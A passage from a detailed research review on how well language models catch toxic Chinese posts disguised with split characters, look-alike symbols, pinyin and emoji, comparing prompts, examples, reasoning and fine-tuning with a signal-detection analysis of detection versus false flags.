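| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% | 52.5% |

Accuracy on the original texts didn't guarantee resistance to disguise. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the originals, at 71%, but it lost a third of its correct decisions when the texts were disguised with look-alike symbols. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview started at 67% and lost less than a tenth of its own.

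Each percentage comes from only about 100 originally correct decisions, so differences of a few points mean little. But the 48-point gap between the best and worst models on look-alike symbols is far too large to be chance.

Comparing answers pair by pair can reveal changes that don't show up in the totals, as in one of Claude Haiku 4.5's results. When only the background was split into parts, the model's published percentages correspond to 99 correct answers on the originals and 100 on the disguised versions. But 11 of the 99 correct answers became wrong on the disguised versions, and 12 wrong answers became right.

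### Small gains from warnings and images

The warning prompt lists ways writers disguise Chinese and includes instructions to consider shape, sound and context, along with a note that disguise itself is not a violation. The warning raised the survival share on text, averaged over all three choices of what to disguise, from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alike symbols.

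These averages combine large gains for a few models with little change or losses for others. When look-alike symbols disguised both parts, the survival share rose 10 points for GPT-5.5 and almost 17 for GPT-5.4 mini, but fell nearly 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the share uses all four labels, it doesn't show whether the warning prevented misses or false flags.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding examples of disguised characters to the warning, using only the two Intern models. The table gives their average survival share on text with both parts disguised:

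| Prompt | Split characters | Look-alike symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 67.0% | 54.8% |
| Warning | 78.0% | 63.0% |
| Warning and character examples | 72.4% | 60.0% |

The examples helped less than the warning alone. Even the warning's 11-point gain on split characters came entirely from Intern-S1-Pro, which rose from 51.9% to 75.8%, while Intern-S2 Preview fell from 82.0% to 80.2%.

Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a different instruction on Danish text. They told four small fine-tuned models to ignore misspellings, slang and unusual punctuation, and F1 fell in six of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence against such instructions, because the models could write up to 100 tokens with the standard prompt but only 20 with the new one. Ignoring odd spelling is also different from using it as a clue to the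 original word.

Showing the text as an image helped with look-alike symbols but made split characters harder. For the ten models that accept images, the average survival share with both parts disguised was:

| Input | Split characters | Look-alike symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Image | 70.2% | 74.1% |

Look-alike characters have different computer codes from the characters they replace, but an image of the text preserves the resemblance. Split characters still look like several characters in an image, and the model may also misread the image.

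Results also depended on the font. When the Intern models received the warning and images with look-alike symbols throughout, switching from a sans-serif to a serif font lowered their survival share from 76.5% to 63.3%. A platform therefore can't assume that converting posts to images will make moderation more reliable.

### Reading, recovery and judgment

The written answers give rough evidence about the three steps described earlier: reading the characters, recovering the words and judging the message. Wang and colleagues assigned each answer to the first step at which it went wrong. A transcription passed if it was at least 85% similar to the text shown, and a recovered message passed if it was at least 70% similar to the original. They also tried looser and stricter cut-offs.

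| First problem found | Main cut-offs | Range across cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24.8% | 16.7% to 33.8% |
| Recovery | 12.0% | 9.6% to 14.6% |
| Judgment | 32.8% | 26.5% to 38.9% |
| None | 30.4% | 25.1% to 34.8% |

The remaining 0.1% of answers were invalid. These shares are of all answers to disguised texts, and they don't show how many errors the disguise caused. Models had mislabelled about half the original texts, so many of the judgment errors would probably have occurred without the disguise.

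A model can also misread a text and still label it correctly. Models labelled about 45% of the disguised texts correctly, but only 30.4% of answers passed all three checks. About 15% of answers therefore had the right label despite a faulty transcription or recovery. In some of these cases, the model may have interpreted the text correctly but fixed its spelling instead of following the instruction to copy it exactly.

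The judgment category also includes failures to recover the words. In one case counted as a judgment error, GPT-5.5 returned a disguised sentence unchanged as its "recovered" message, with 喜欢 ("like") still written as 喜又欠. Enough of the sentence was intact for it to pass the 70% cut-off. The shares therefore can't show which step most needs improvement.

Annotators correctly named single disguised characters in 99.1% of attempts, but the researchers did not test how often disguise changes people's labels for whole sentences. Part of the models' drop in performance could therefore come from sentences that people would also find harder to judge.

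### Uncertain labels and repeated runs

Annotators often disagreed about the original texts. Before they settled their differences, their agreement on the four labels had a kappa of 0.333, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On 100 texts that received a fuller check, kappa was 0.462. Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements under written guidelines, but many labels remain open to argument. These uncertain labels probably explain some of the models' low accuracy on the originals.

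Pairing reduces the effect of wrong labels, because both versions keep the same label, but doesn't eliminate it. If the shared label is wrong and the model switches to the better answer on the disguised version, the test counts that switch as a new error.

The results also depend on how context-dependent texts are counted. These texts make up about a third of those counted as harmless, although some might prove harmful with more context. Leaving them out would increase the rise in false flags from 4.7 points to 5.6, the figure for benign texts alone. A harmful text that the classifier labels "context-dependent" counts as a miss, even though a platform might send it to a moderator.

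Some of the "original" texts already contain disguised words, because SinoGlyphBench keeps the RedNote users' own respellings in the comments it takes from PCR-ToxiCN. For these texts, the paired results measure the effect of adding a second disguise, which may differ from the effect of disguising plain text.

Finally, a model can give different answers to the same text. Wang and colleagues used the least random setting where they could, but the published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 90 of the 157 originals correctly in one set of runs and 94 in another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar variation when language models graded answers. At the least random setting, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on repeated inputs 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini did so 7.9% of the time.

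Random changes lower the survival share even if a disguise has no effect, so disguise alone probably reversed less than 24.3% of the models' correct decisions. The average changes in misses and false flags are more reliable, because random variation affects both versions and tends to cancel out. SinoGlyphBench doesn't correct for random changes, but Zhang and colleagues did in their study. They collected 20 answers to each question without the added words, used the variation among them to estimate how much change would occur by chance, and subtracted that estimate.

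### Newer models restore most disguised messages

In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several models that SinoGlyphBench does not cover. They wrote 600 Chinese messages directing people to websites and disguised each in six ways, using homophones, split characters, extra symbols and altered addresses. Models had to restore the message, identify the requested action and recover the address.

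| Model | Address recovered | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 39.1% | 25.3% |

The last column counts a message as a failure if even one character is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's restored messages differed from the originals by only about one character in ninety. Qwen3.6 Plus, among the most robust models in SinoGlyphBench, did poorly here. A moderator can often label a message without recovering every character, but a web address with one wrong character is useless.

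Liu and colleagues found that some newer models can undo heavy disguise. They did not ask for toxicity labels or test undisguised versions of the messages, so their results don't show how many insults those models would still miss or how many harmless posts they would flag.

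## What examples and hints in the prompt change

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to help a model with disguised text, because it requires no training and the operator can undo it immediately. The operator can add labelled examples, tell the model to restore the text before judging it, or supply a clue such as how the text is pronounced.

### Ten examples for each disguise

Yang and colleagues added ten examples of a disguise to their usual Chinese prompt, then measured how much disguised toxic text and how much benign text two models flagged. They did this for three of CNTP's disguises.

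| Model | Prompt | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Benign text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ten examples | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 3.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No examples | 56.0% | 41.7% | 59.4% | 2.24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ten examples | 81.8% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 2.47% |

Detection of pinyin initials nearly doubled for GPT-4o-mini and more than doubled for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini flagged about 35 more of the 2,696 benign sentences than before. DeepSeek-V3 flagged about six more, which could easily be chance.

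These figures don't support the warning in Yang and colleagues' abstract that examples in the prompt, like fine-tuning, may make models "misidentify many normal Chinese contents as toxic". Fine-tuning did raise GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate to about 31%, but in their discussion Yang and colleagues call the rate with examples in the prompt "comparable" to the rate without them.

Even a small rise in the share of harmless posts flagged can matter when toxic text is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic and that ten of those are disguised with pinyin initials. At GPT-4o-mini's rates, adding the examples would catch about four more of the ten but also flag about 127 more harmless posts. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, it would catch about four more and flag about 23 more harmless posts. An operator might therefore use the longer prompt only on posts with unusual spelling.

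But the experiment doesn't show how the examples affect disguised harmless posts, because CNTP contains none. The examples may have led the models to treat the disguise itself as a sign of toxicity. Yang and colleagues describe the examples as disguised toxic sentences with labels of 0 or 1, but don't say how many had each label. If few or none were harmless, the prompt gave the models little evidence that people also disguise harmless words.

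### Which examples to choose

Adding examples can lower detection. When Yang and colleagues' detailed Chinese prompt included eight undisguised examples, GPT-4o-mini caught about half as many toxic sentences disguised with split characters or pinyin initials as it did without examples.

Examples seem to work better when they resemble the text to be judged. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) gave Llama-3-8B 48 examples from standard datasets and asked it to find toxic, spam or negative text. Its F1 was 88.7% on those datasets but 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon, which are messier. When they took the examples from Mastodon and added a reason for each label, F1 on the posts rose to 87.5%. They made both changes at once, so this comparison doesn't show which helped more.

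Similar examples don't always help a model detect toxicity, though. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes a test in which a program searched the training data for the examples most similar to each text. These examples improved toxicity detection in only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only when the prompt contained at least three of them. They did help all four models identify which group a text was about.

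Results can also depend on which examples are chosen. *SMARTER* (2025) compares three random draws of 16 examples per category. When GPT-5-chat sorted veiled hate speech into six kinds, its score ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 depending on the draw. The paper describes GPT-4o-mini as especially variable. Six-way sorting is harder than a toxic-or-benign decision, so the variation in CNTP is probably smaller. But Yang and colleagues give only one result for each model and disguise, and a different set of ten examples might have produced noticeably different rates.

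### Correct labels based on wrong readings

Yang and colleagues also had people check the models' explanations to see whether the models had interpreted the disguised text correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the checked cases with split characters, 60% of those with pinyin initials and 30% of those with emoji. DeepSeek-V3 misread 70%, 68% and 47%, respectively.

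A wrong reading can still lead to the correct label, as in the sentence where GPT-4o-mini mistook a split "monkey" for "dog". The sentence compares a man to a monkey, then adds that it's no wonder people discriminate against him, with the word for "discriminate", 歧视, split into 止支礻见. GPT-4o-mini mistook the first two pieces for a derogatory word for a prostitute, a different character that also contains 支, so it labelled the sentence toxic partly because of an insult that wasn't there.

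A model that makes such a mistake may still have a sound reason for its label. If it confuses one insulting animal comparison with another, it has still recognized the insult, and a moderator who needs only a label may not care. The prostitute reading is more worrying, because the model turned an ordinary verb into an insult. The same error in a harmless sentence would produce a false flag. A wrong explanation is also a problem when a moderator relies on it to decide an appeal.

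The misinterpretation rates are rough because they seem to come from small samples. GPT-4o-mini's three rates match 22, 18 and 9 misreadings out of 30 cases. Two of DeepSeek-V3's rates also fit samples of 30, and the third, printed as 67.67%, may be a misprint for 66.67%. With 30 cases, a measured rate of 73% could reflect a true rate from about 56% to 86%. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the cases or how serious a misreading had to be to count.

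More importantly, they give no misinterpretation rate for the prompt without examples, and the models may have misread text as often or more often with that prompt. The high rates show that the models often flagged text they had misread, but not that the examples caused the misreadings.

### How examples can favour one label

The labels on examples can also influence a model, regardless of what the example sentences say. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Calibrate Before Use* by having GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, changing only their order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, which is close to guessing, to 93.4%.

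They traced much of this instability to majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common label among the examples, and recency bias, a tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end. Recency bias can be the stronger of the two. When three positive examples came before one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative. In a toxicity prompt, either bias could make a model flag more text of every kind if most of the examples, or the last few, were toxic.

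Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave this input a 61.8% chance of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. They corrected later answers by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. A review with a 60% chance of being positive would then score 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label would change from positive to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

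This method would need changing for moderation because it assumes that a meaningless input should be equally likely to get either label. That is reasonable for a balanced set of film reviews, but a toxicity detector should call "N/A" benign. Suppose it gives "N/A" a 2% chance of being toxic and a harmless post a 5% chance. The correction would raise the post's chance to 72%, producing a false flag. It would be safer to use the test to compare the scores for "N/A" with and without the examples, which would show how much the examples had shifted the model.

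The correction also requires extra runs for every new set of examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this is impractical when a system chooses different examples for each text.

More recent work finds that label bias can still be extreme in some models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to eight billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. In one task, the models decided whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models recognized at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Even one exception could help, as Qwen3-8B recognized 42% of the dogs when seven examples were labeled "cat" and none when all eight were.

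The position of the exception also mattered. In one test, a single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers still favoured the correct answer, but the later layers replaced it with the label from the examples, so a model can interpret a text correctly and still give the wrong label.

Models trained to follow instructions seem less vulnerable. When Liu tested a small instruction-tuned Llama model, chat-format prompts reduced the gap between one-sided and balanced examples to 18 percentage points. By contrast, an instruction-tuned Qwen model did better with one-sided examples than with balanced ones. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on another family of models, found that majority-label bias was weaker in larger and instruction-tuned versions.

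This fits the CNTP results. If the ten examples had just made GPT-4o-mini repeat the label "toxic", it would have flagged far more than 4% of the plain benign sentences. The examples may still have created a narrower bias that applies only when the text looks disguised. Liu suggests ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example that differs from the others. In a prompt about disguised insults, that example could be a harmless respelling, although Liu did not test toxicity detection.

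### Restoring the text before judging it

Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model how to work, which they call Chinese-Aware Chain-of-Thought, or CA-CoT. It divides the task into three steps:

1. Check whether the tone or meaning suggests an attack, insult or threat.
2. Look for split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, and restore the original words.
3. Judge the restored sentence together with the original, labelling ordinary criticism and meaningless text as benign.

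The model has to write out its result for each step. The table compares this prompt with the ten examples, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Disguise | Detected, ten examples | Detected, CA-CoT | Misread, ten examples | Misread, CA-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split characters | 87.1% | 97.3% | 73% | 48% |
| Pinyin initials | 92.5% | 93.6% | 60% | 39% |
| Emoji | 88.4% | 93.9% | 30% | 13% |

CA-CoT caught the most disguised text and flagged 3.15% of the benign sentences, compared with 3.99% for the ten examples and 2.71% for the original prompt. That is only about a dozen more false flags than the original prompt's 73.

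The drop in misreadings is probably real, although the samples were again small. The published rates are consistent with 11 misreadings in 23 cases, 9 in 23 and 4 in 31. Any one of the three drops could be due to chance, but overall misreadings fell from 49 in 90 cases to 24 in 77, which is unlikely to be chance alone if the two samples were chosen in the same way.

It's less clear which part of the prompt helped. CA-CoT also contains worked examples, names the same three disguises used in the test and requires the model to write out the restored text. Yang and colleagues did not test these parts separately. They tried CA-CoT on only one model, and not on homophones in Chinese characters, the disguise that the models in CNTP missed most often. As with the ten examples, they did not test it on disguised benign text.

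A warning alone seems to achieve much less. In SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues found that warning models about disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they preserved by only about one percentage point. The models had to write out the intended message with or without the warning, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of restoring the text.

### Reasoning step by step without restoring the text

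General instructions to reason before answering had a different effect on the RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN. Guo and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in five models:

| Model | Offensive caught, direct | Offensive caught, step by step | Inoffensive flagged, direct | Inoffensive flagged, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 37.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.2% | 41.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
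| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% | 40.4% | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 15.2% | 6.0% |

All five models caught fewer offensive comments. One comment literally reads "This building is sheltered from the wind", but it sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o's reasoning was orderly, but it analysed the literal sentence, never recovered the insult, and stated that the comment contained no offensive homophones.

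The prompt had already told the models that the text might contain homophones, so mentioning disguise can't by itself explain CA-CoT's better results. CA-CoT's more specific instructions and examples may have helped. The texts also differed, since a split character or a string of initials looks odd, whereas the sentence about the building makes sense as written.

Guo and colleagues conclude from the lower detection rates and F1 scores that step-by-step reasoning can hinder detection. This is clearly right for GPT-4o and Llama, which missed more offensive comments without making fewer false flags. With reasoning, the two larger Qwen models missed more offensive comments but made fewer false flags. Qwen2.5-72B caught 29 fewer offensive comments and flagged 23 fewer inoffensive ones. If one comment in a hundred were offensive and these rates held, reasoning would raise its precision from 3.8%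 to 7.4%. A platform that wanted to limit wrongful removals might therefore prefer to use reasoning despite the lower F1.

Reasoning can also make a classifier miss more unsafe text when its threshold is set to keep false flags rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognize unsafe requests and responses. They did not study disguised text in particular. Reasoning improved the model's overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe text, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

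They attribute this to overconfidence. As a model writes out its reasons, its score often moves towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. For one safe message, the model's estimate of the chance that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A higher threshold can't remove such an error without also removing many correct flags.

Changing the prompt can recover part of the loss. Chegini and colleagues told the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain. On one dataset, this raised detection from 21.5% to 40.1% with false positives still limited to 1%. Even with such instructions, the models generally did better at this limit when they answered without reasoning. CA-CoT's false-positive rate was about 3%, and nobody has published its detection rate at a stricter limit.

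### The dispute over pinyin

For homophones, another possible hint in the prompt is the pinyin, which a program can produce automatically. In the comment about the building, the pinyin might help the model identify what the sentence sounds like.

Xiao and colleagues added pinyin to the text in ToxiCloakCN and wrote that it made all the models worse on homophones, but their results show small gains for GPT-4o. The table gives macro-F1 for the text alone and for the text with pinyin.

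| Model and prompt language | Homophones, text | Homophones, with pinyin | Plain, text | Plain, with pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.709 | 0.719 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chinese | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.689 | 0.672 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, Chinese | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.691 | 0.690 |

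With pinyin, the three smaller models did worse on homophones, or at best equally well if the prompt was in English. Their fine-tuning data had no added disguises, so the pinyin usually repeated what the characters showed, and the models had few examples from which to learn to use it when the two disagreed.

GPT-4o's gains from adding pinyin to the text, 0.014 and 0.010, are too small to settle the question. Xiao and colleagues also gave the models the pinyin without any characters. A sentence and its homophone version should have the same pinyin, and the three smaller models scored the same on both. GPT-4o's scores differed by 0.018 with the Chinese prompt and 0.029 with the English one, and both differences are larger than those gains. Either the pinyin differed slightly, or GPT-4o answered differently when given the same input twice.

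Guo and colleagues found clearer gains when they added pinyin without tone marks to the RedNote comments:

| Model | Offensive caught, text | Offensive caught, with pinyin | Inoffensive flagged, text | Inoffensive flagged, with pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 6 of 250 | 9 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 of 250 | 145 of 250 | 37 of 250 | 39 of 250 |

They present this as a correction to the earlier finding, but both studies found that pinyin helped GPT-4o with homophones. The disagreement comes mainly from how Xiao and colleagues described their results. The gain may also be larger in PCR-ToxiCN because it has many near-homophones, and words that differ only in tone are spelled the same in pinyin without tone marks.

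Even with pinyin, GPT-4o missed half of the offensive comments. Guo and colleagues did not measure how pinyin affects classification of text without respellings, but Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that it makes it worse. With a Chinese prompt, adding pinyin lowered GPT-4o's macro-F1 on such text by 0.033, more than twice as much as it raised the score on homophones.

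## How fine-tuning on a few examples makes a model flag harmless text

After fine-tuning a model, an operator can leave the examples out of the prompt, which saves money on a platform with millions of posts. But when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, it began to flag almost a third of the harmless text.

### Ten examples and about three updates

The experiment produced three versions of the model, tuned on 10, 20 and 40 sentences from CNTP. The table shows how much disguised toxic text and how much benign text each version flagged.

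| Tuning examples | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Benign text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 32.8% |
| 40 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

After training on ten examples, the model wrongly flagged about 825 of the 2,696 benign sentences, up from 73. Quadrupling the number of examples had little further effect on false positives or false negatives. The false-positive rates of the three tuned versions differ by at most 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

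Yang and colleagues report only one training run for each number of examples. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* that fine-tuning on so few examples is unstable. Ten different sentences might therefore have given a noticeably different result. But all three runs ended above 30%, so the rise is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

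Yang and colleagues trained the model for only three epochs, or passes through the examples. The training program updated the model's weights once after each batch of up to 16 examples. Ten examples fit in one batch, twenty need two, and forty need three, so the models received about three, six, and nine updates, respectively, assuming the program kept the incomplete last batch. The researchers also set the learning-rate multiplier to 0.1, which makes each update smaller than at a setting of 1.

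Three updates can still change many labels, because the model only has to choose between "0" and "1". If it gives a harmless complaint a 40% chance of being toxic, a modest increase is enough to flip the label. Each update makes the desired answer more likely after the whole input, and most of that input (the instructions, the definition of toxicity and the answer format) is the same every time. What the model learns from these shared parts affects its answer to every later text with the same prompt. The optimizer, AdamW, also adjusts for the size of the error signal, so its first update is about as large when the model is nearly right as when it is badly wrong.

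This account follows from how training generally works. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o-mini's weights, so outside researchers can't check which of them changed.

The tuned model's higher detection rates do not seem to come from reading disguised text better. People who checked its explanations found that it had misread 74% of the cases with split characters, 63% of those with pinyin initials and 43% of those with emoji. With ten examples in the prompt instead of tuning, the rates were 73%, 60% and 30%. The samples were again small, as the tuned model's percentages fit 20 misreadings in 27 cases, 17 in 27 and 12 in 28. That is too few cases to show that tuning made the model read worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

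### A general shift or a rule about spelling

At least two lessons from the examples could produce false flags. The model may have become readier to answer "toxic" whatever the text, which amounts to a general shift. Or it may have learned a narrower rule, that odd spelling means toxic. The two explanations predict different results on harmless text:

| Explanation | Plain benign text | Disguised benign text |
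|---|---|---|
| General shift | Many more false flags | Many more false flags |
| Spelling rule | Little change | Many more false flags |
| Both | Many more false flags | Even more false flags |

Yang and colleagues measured only the middle column, false positives on undisguised benign sentences, and the rate rose more than tenfold. A rule that applied only to altered spelling would not have affected most of these sentences, so the general shift is the better explanation. This is an inference from one number, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

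The benign sentences come from social media, so they can also contain emoji, slang and abbreviations that people use naturally. In the one false flag that Yang and colleagues print, the writer admires someone who runs five kilometres a day and jokes that their own leg would break, using emoji for "awesome" and "leg". The tuned model classified the sentence as toxic and identified the breaking leg as the offensive part. It had apparently interpreted the leg emoji correctly but misclassified the message.

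That sentence fits either explanation. But the spelling rule could explain the whole rise only if at least 28 in every 100 benign sentences contained something the model treated as a disguise. That seems high for unaltered text, though the paper gives no count.

The explanation depends largely on how many of the tuning examples were toxic, which the paper doesn't state. If the examples were all disguised sentences from CNTP, which are all toxic, then every label was "1", and the easiest way to fit them was to answer "1" more often. If half were plain benign sentences, tuning would also have trained the model to keep answering "0" to ordinary text, and the false-positive rate of 31% would be harder to explain. Either way, the model still labelled more than two thirds of the benign sentences correctly, so it did not simply learn to answer "1" every time.

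The examples may instead have taught the model to disregard the prompt's instruction to label unclear text as benign, which would be an explanation between a general shift and a spelling rule. The instruction applies to insults that the model can't decipher, but the training examples labeled them "toxic". The model may have learned to ignore the instruction, and perhaps to treat unclear text as suspicious. It would then flag fragments, in-jokes and remarks that need context, however they were spelled. Sorting the roughly 825 false flags by content would show whether such sentences are overrepresented.

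It's also unclear which disguises the tuning examples contained, because Yang and colleagues write that they adopted split characters, pinyin initials and emoji and then selected one of the three. If each model was trained on only one disguise, it didn't learn to undo the other two, so the rise in their detection would be further evidence of a general shift toward flagging text.

Experiments on other tasks show that both kinds of lesson are possible. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time and tested each version on the others. In one comparison, they raised the share of negative product reviews in the tuning data from about 20% to 50%. The model's preference for the negative label carried over to film reviews, where it called too many reviews negative and its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

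But that preference may have come from a surface feature. The negative product reviews were longer than the positive ones, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat long reviews as negative. If so, a narrow rule about length looked like a general shift on film reviews because most of them are long. A rule about emoji or slang could likewise look like a general shift on social media posts. The comparison is loose, since these models trained on up to 10,000 examples instead of ten.

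Surface features can mislead a tuned model even when its test scores are high. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes models trained on about 1,700 examples to detect bias in another model's verdicts. A version trained on labels alone did well on the original test. When the researchers changed the format of the answers, it misclassified unbiased verdicts, including all of those in the test on answer length. A version trained on written reasoning as well as labels remained accurate. Yang and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, since a model could do well on it just by recognizing disguise.

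More examples might have helped. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam and chose option C too often. This preference faded as the number of tuning examples rose, and had almost disappeared at around 75 to 125. Iqbal and colleagues found that a small trained classifier needed 100 to 250 labelled examples to recognize hate speech better than Jev, a commercial model used without task-specific training. Both figures are well above the 40 examples in the largest CNTP run. But extra examples can correct a preference for one label only if they include enough examples of the other label.

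### Measuring discrimination and the threshold separately

A classifier can detect more toxic text because it tells toxic and benign text apart better, or because it flags more of everything. Signal detection theory can be used to measure how much each contributes to a higher detection rate.

Suppose that a classifier gives every text a score for how toxic it seems and flags all texts above some threshold. Toxic texts score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. The theory usually assumes that the scores in each group form a bell curve and that both curves have the same spread. Two numbers then describe the classifier:

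- **Discrimination**, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0, the classifier can't tell the groups apart.
- **The threshold**, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means that the classifier is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means that it flags readily.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two measures, under the names in its title, to study when language models act. Both can be calculated from the detection rate H and the false-positive rate F:

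d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its average, z(84%) is about 1, and z(2.5%) is about −2.

Before tuning, GPT-4o-mini flagged 2.71% of benign texts, which on a bell curve puts the threshold 1.925 standard deviations above the benign average. It also caught 59.01% of toxic texts with split characters, which puts the threshold 0.228 standard deviations below the toxic average. The two averages were therefore 1.925 + 0.228 = 2.15 standard deviations apart. Their midpoint was 1.08 standard deviations above the benign average, so the threshold was 0.85 above the midpoint.

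After tuning on ten examples, the model caught 98.13% of toxic texts but also flagged 30.59% of benign ones. The distance between the toxic and benign averages had grown to 2.59, and the threshold had moved to 0.79 below their midpoint, which left it only 0.508 above the benign average and 2.081 below the toxic one.

The same calculation for the other disguises and for the two prompts from the previous section gives:

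| Set-up | Split characters: d′ | c | Pinyin initials: d′ | c | Emoji: d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.15 | +0.85 | 1.94 | +0.96 | 2.55 | +0.65 |
| Tuned on ten examples | 2.59 | −0.79 | 2.72 | −0.85 | 2.16 | −0.57 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 2.88 | +0.31 | 3.19 | +0.16 | 2.95 | +0.28 |
| CA-CoT | 3.79 | −0.04 | 3.38 | +0.17 | 3.40 | +0.16 |

Tuning moved the threshold by about 1.6 standard deviations for split characters but improved discrimination between toxic and harmless text by only 0.4, and it made discrimination worse for emoji. Both prompts improved discrimination more than tuning did on every disguise and moved the threshold much less.

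Lowering the threshold could by itself account for about 36 of the 39 percentage points that tuning added to the detection rate. If tuning had lowered the threshold enough to flag 30.59% of benign text but left discrimination at 2.15, the model would have caught 95% of the toxic texts with split characters, compared with the 98% it actually caught.

The calculation also works the other way. Suppose that each set-up had a threshold that flagged 2.71% of benign text, the original rate. The predicted detection rates for split characters would be:

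| Set-up | Toxic text caught at 2.71% false positives |
|---|---|
| No examples | 59% |
| Tuned on ten examples | 75% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 83% |
| CA-CoT | 97% |

On these figures, tuning taught the model something useful about split characters, and an operator might keep part of the benefit by raising the threshold for flagging a post. The operator would need the probabilities behind the model's labels and enough labelled ordinary posts to choose the new threshold. This would work only if the tuned model still gave harmless posts lower toxicity probabilities than toxic posts. Raising the threshold would not help with emoji, where the same calculation predicts a detection rate of 59%, down from 73% before tuning.

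The lower threshold is also consistent with the high misinterpretation rates, since a model that needs less evidence to flag a text will more often flag one because of a misreading.

Other instructions can also move a model's threshold, though usually by less. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests, treating a refusal as a flag. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The average threshold was 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 when it stressed answering directly, with a difference in the same direction in all 13 models. Average discrimination stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 for the kinds of prompt that differed most clearly. More specific instructions made models readier to refuse without reliably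 making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

The gap between those two kinds of prompt is 0.25, and tuning GPT-4o-mini on ten examples moved its threshold more than six times as far, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The prompts used with CNTP, by contrast, mainly improved discrimination. A likely reason is that Gupta and Tanwisuth told models what to prioritize, while the CNTP prompts also explained how writers disguise words, which the models didn't know.

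### How far the calculation depends on its assumptions

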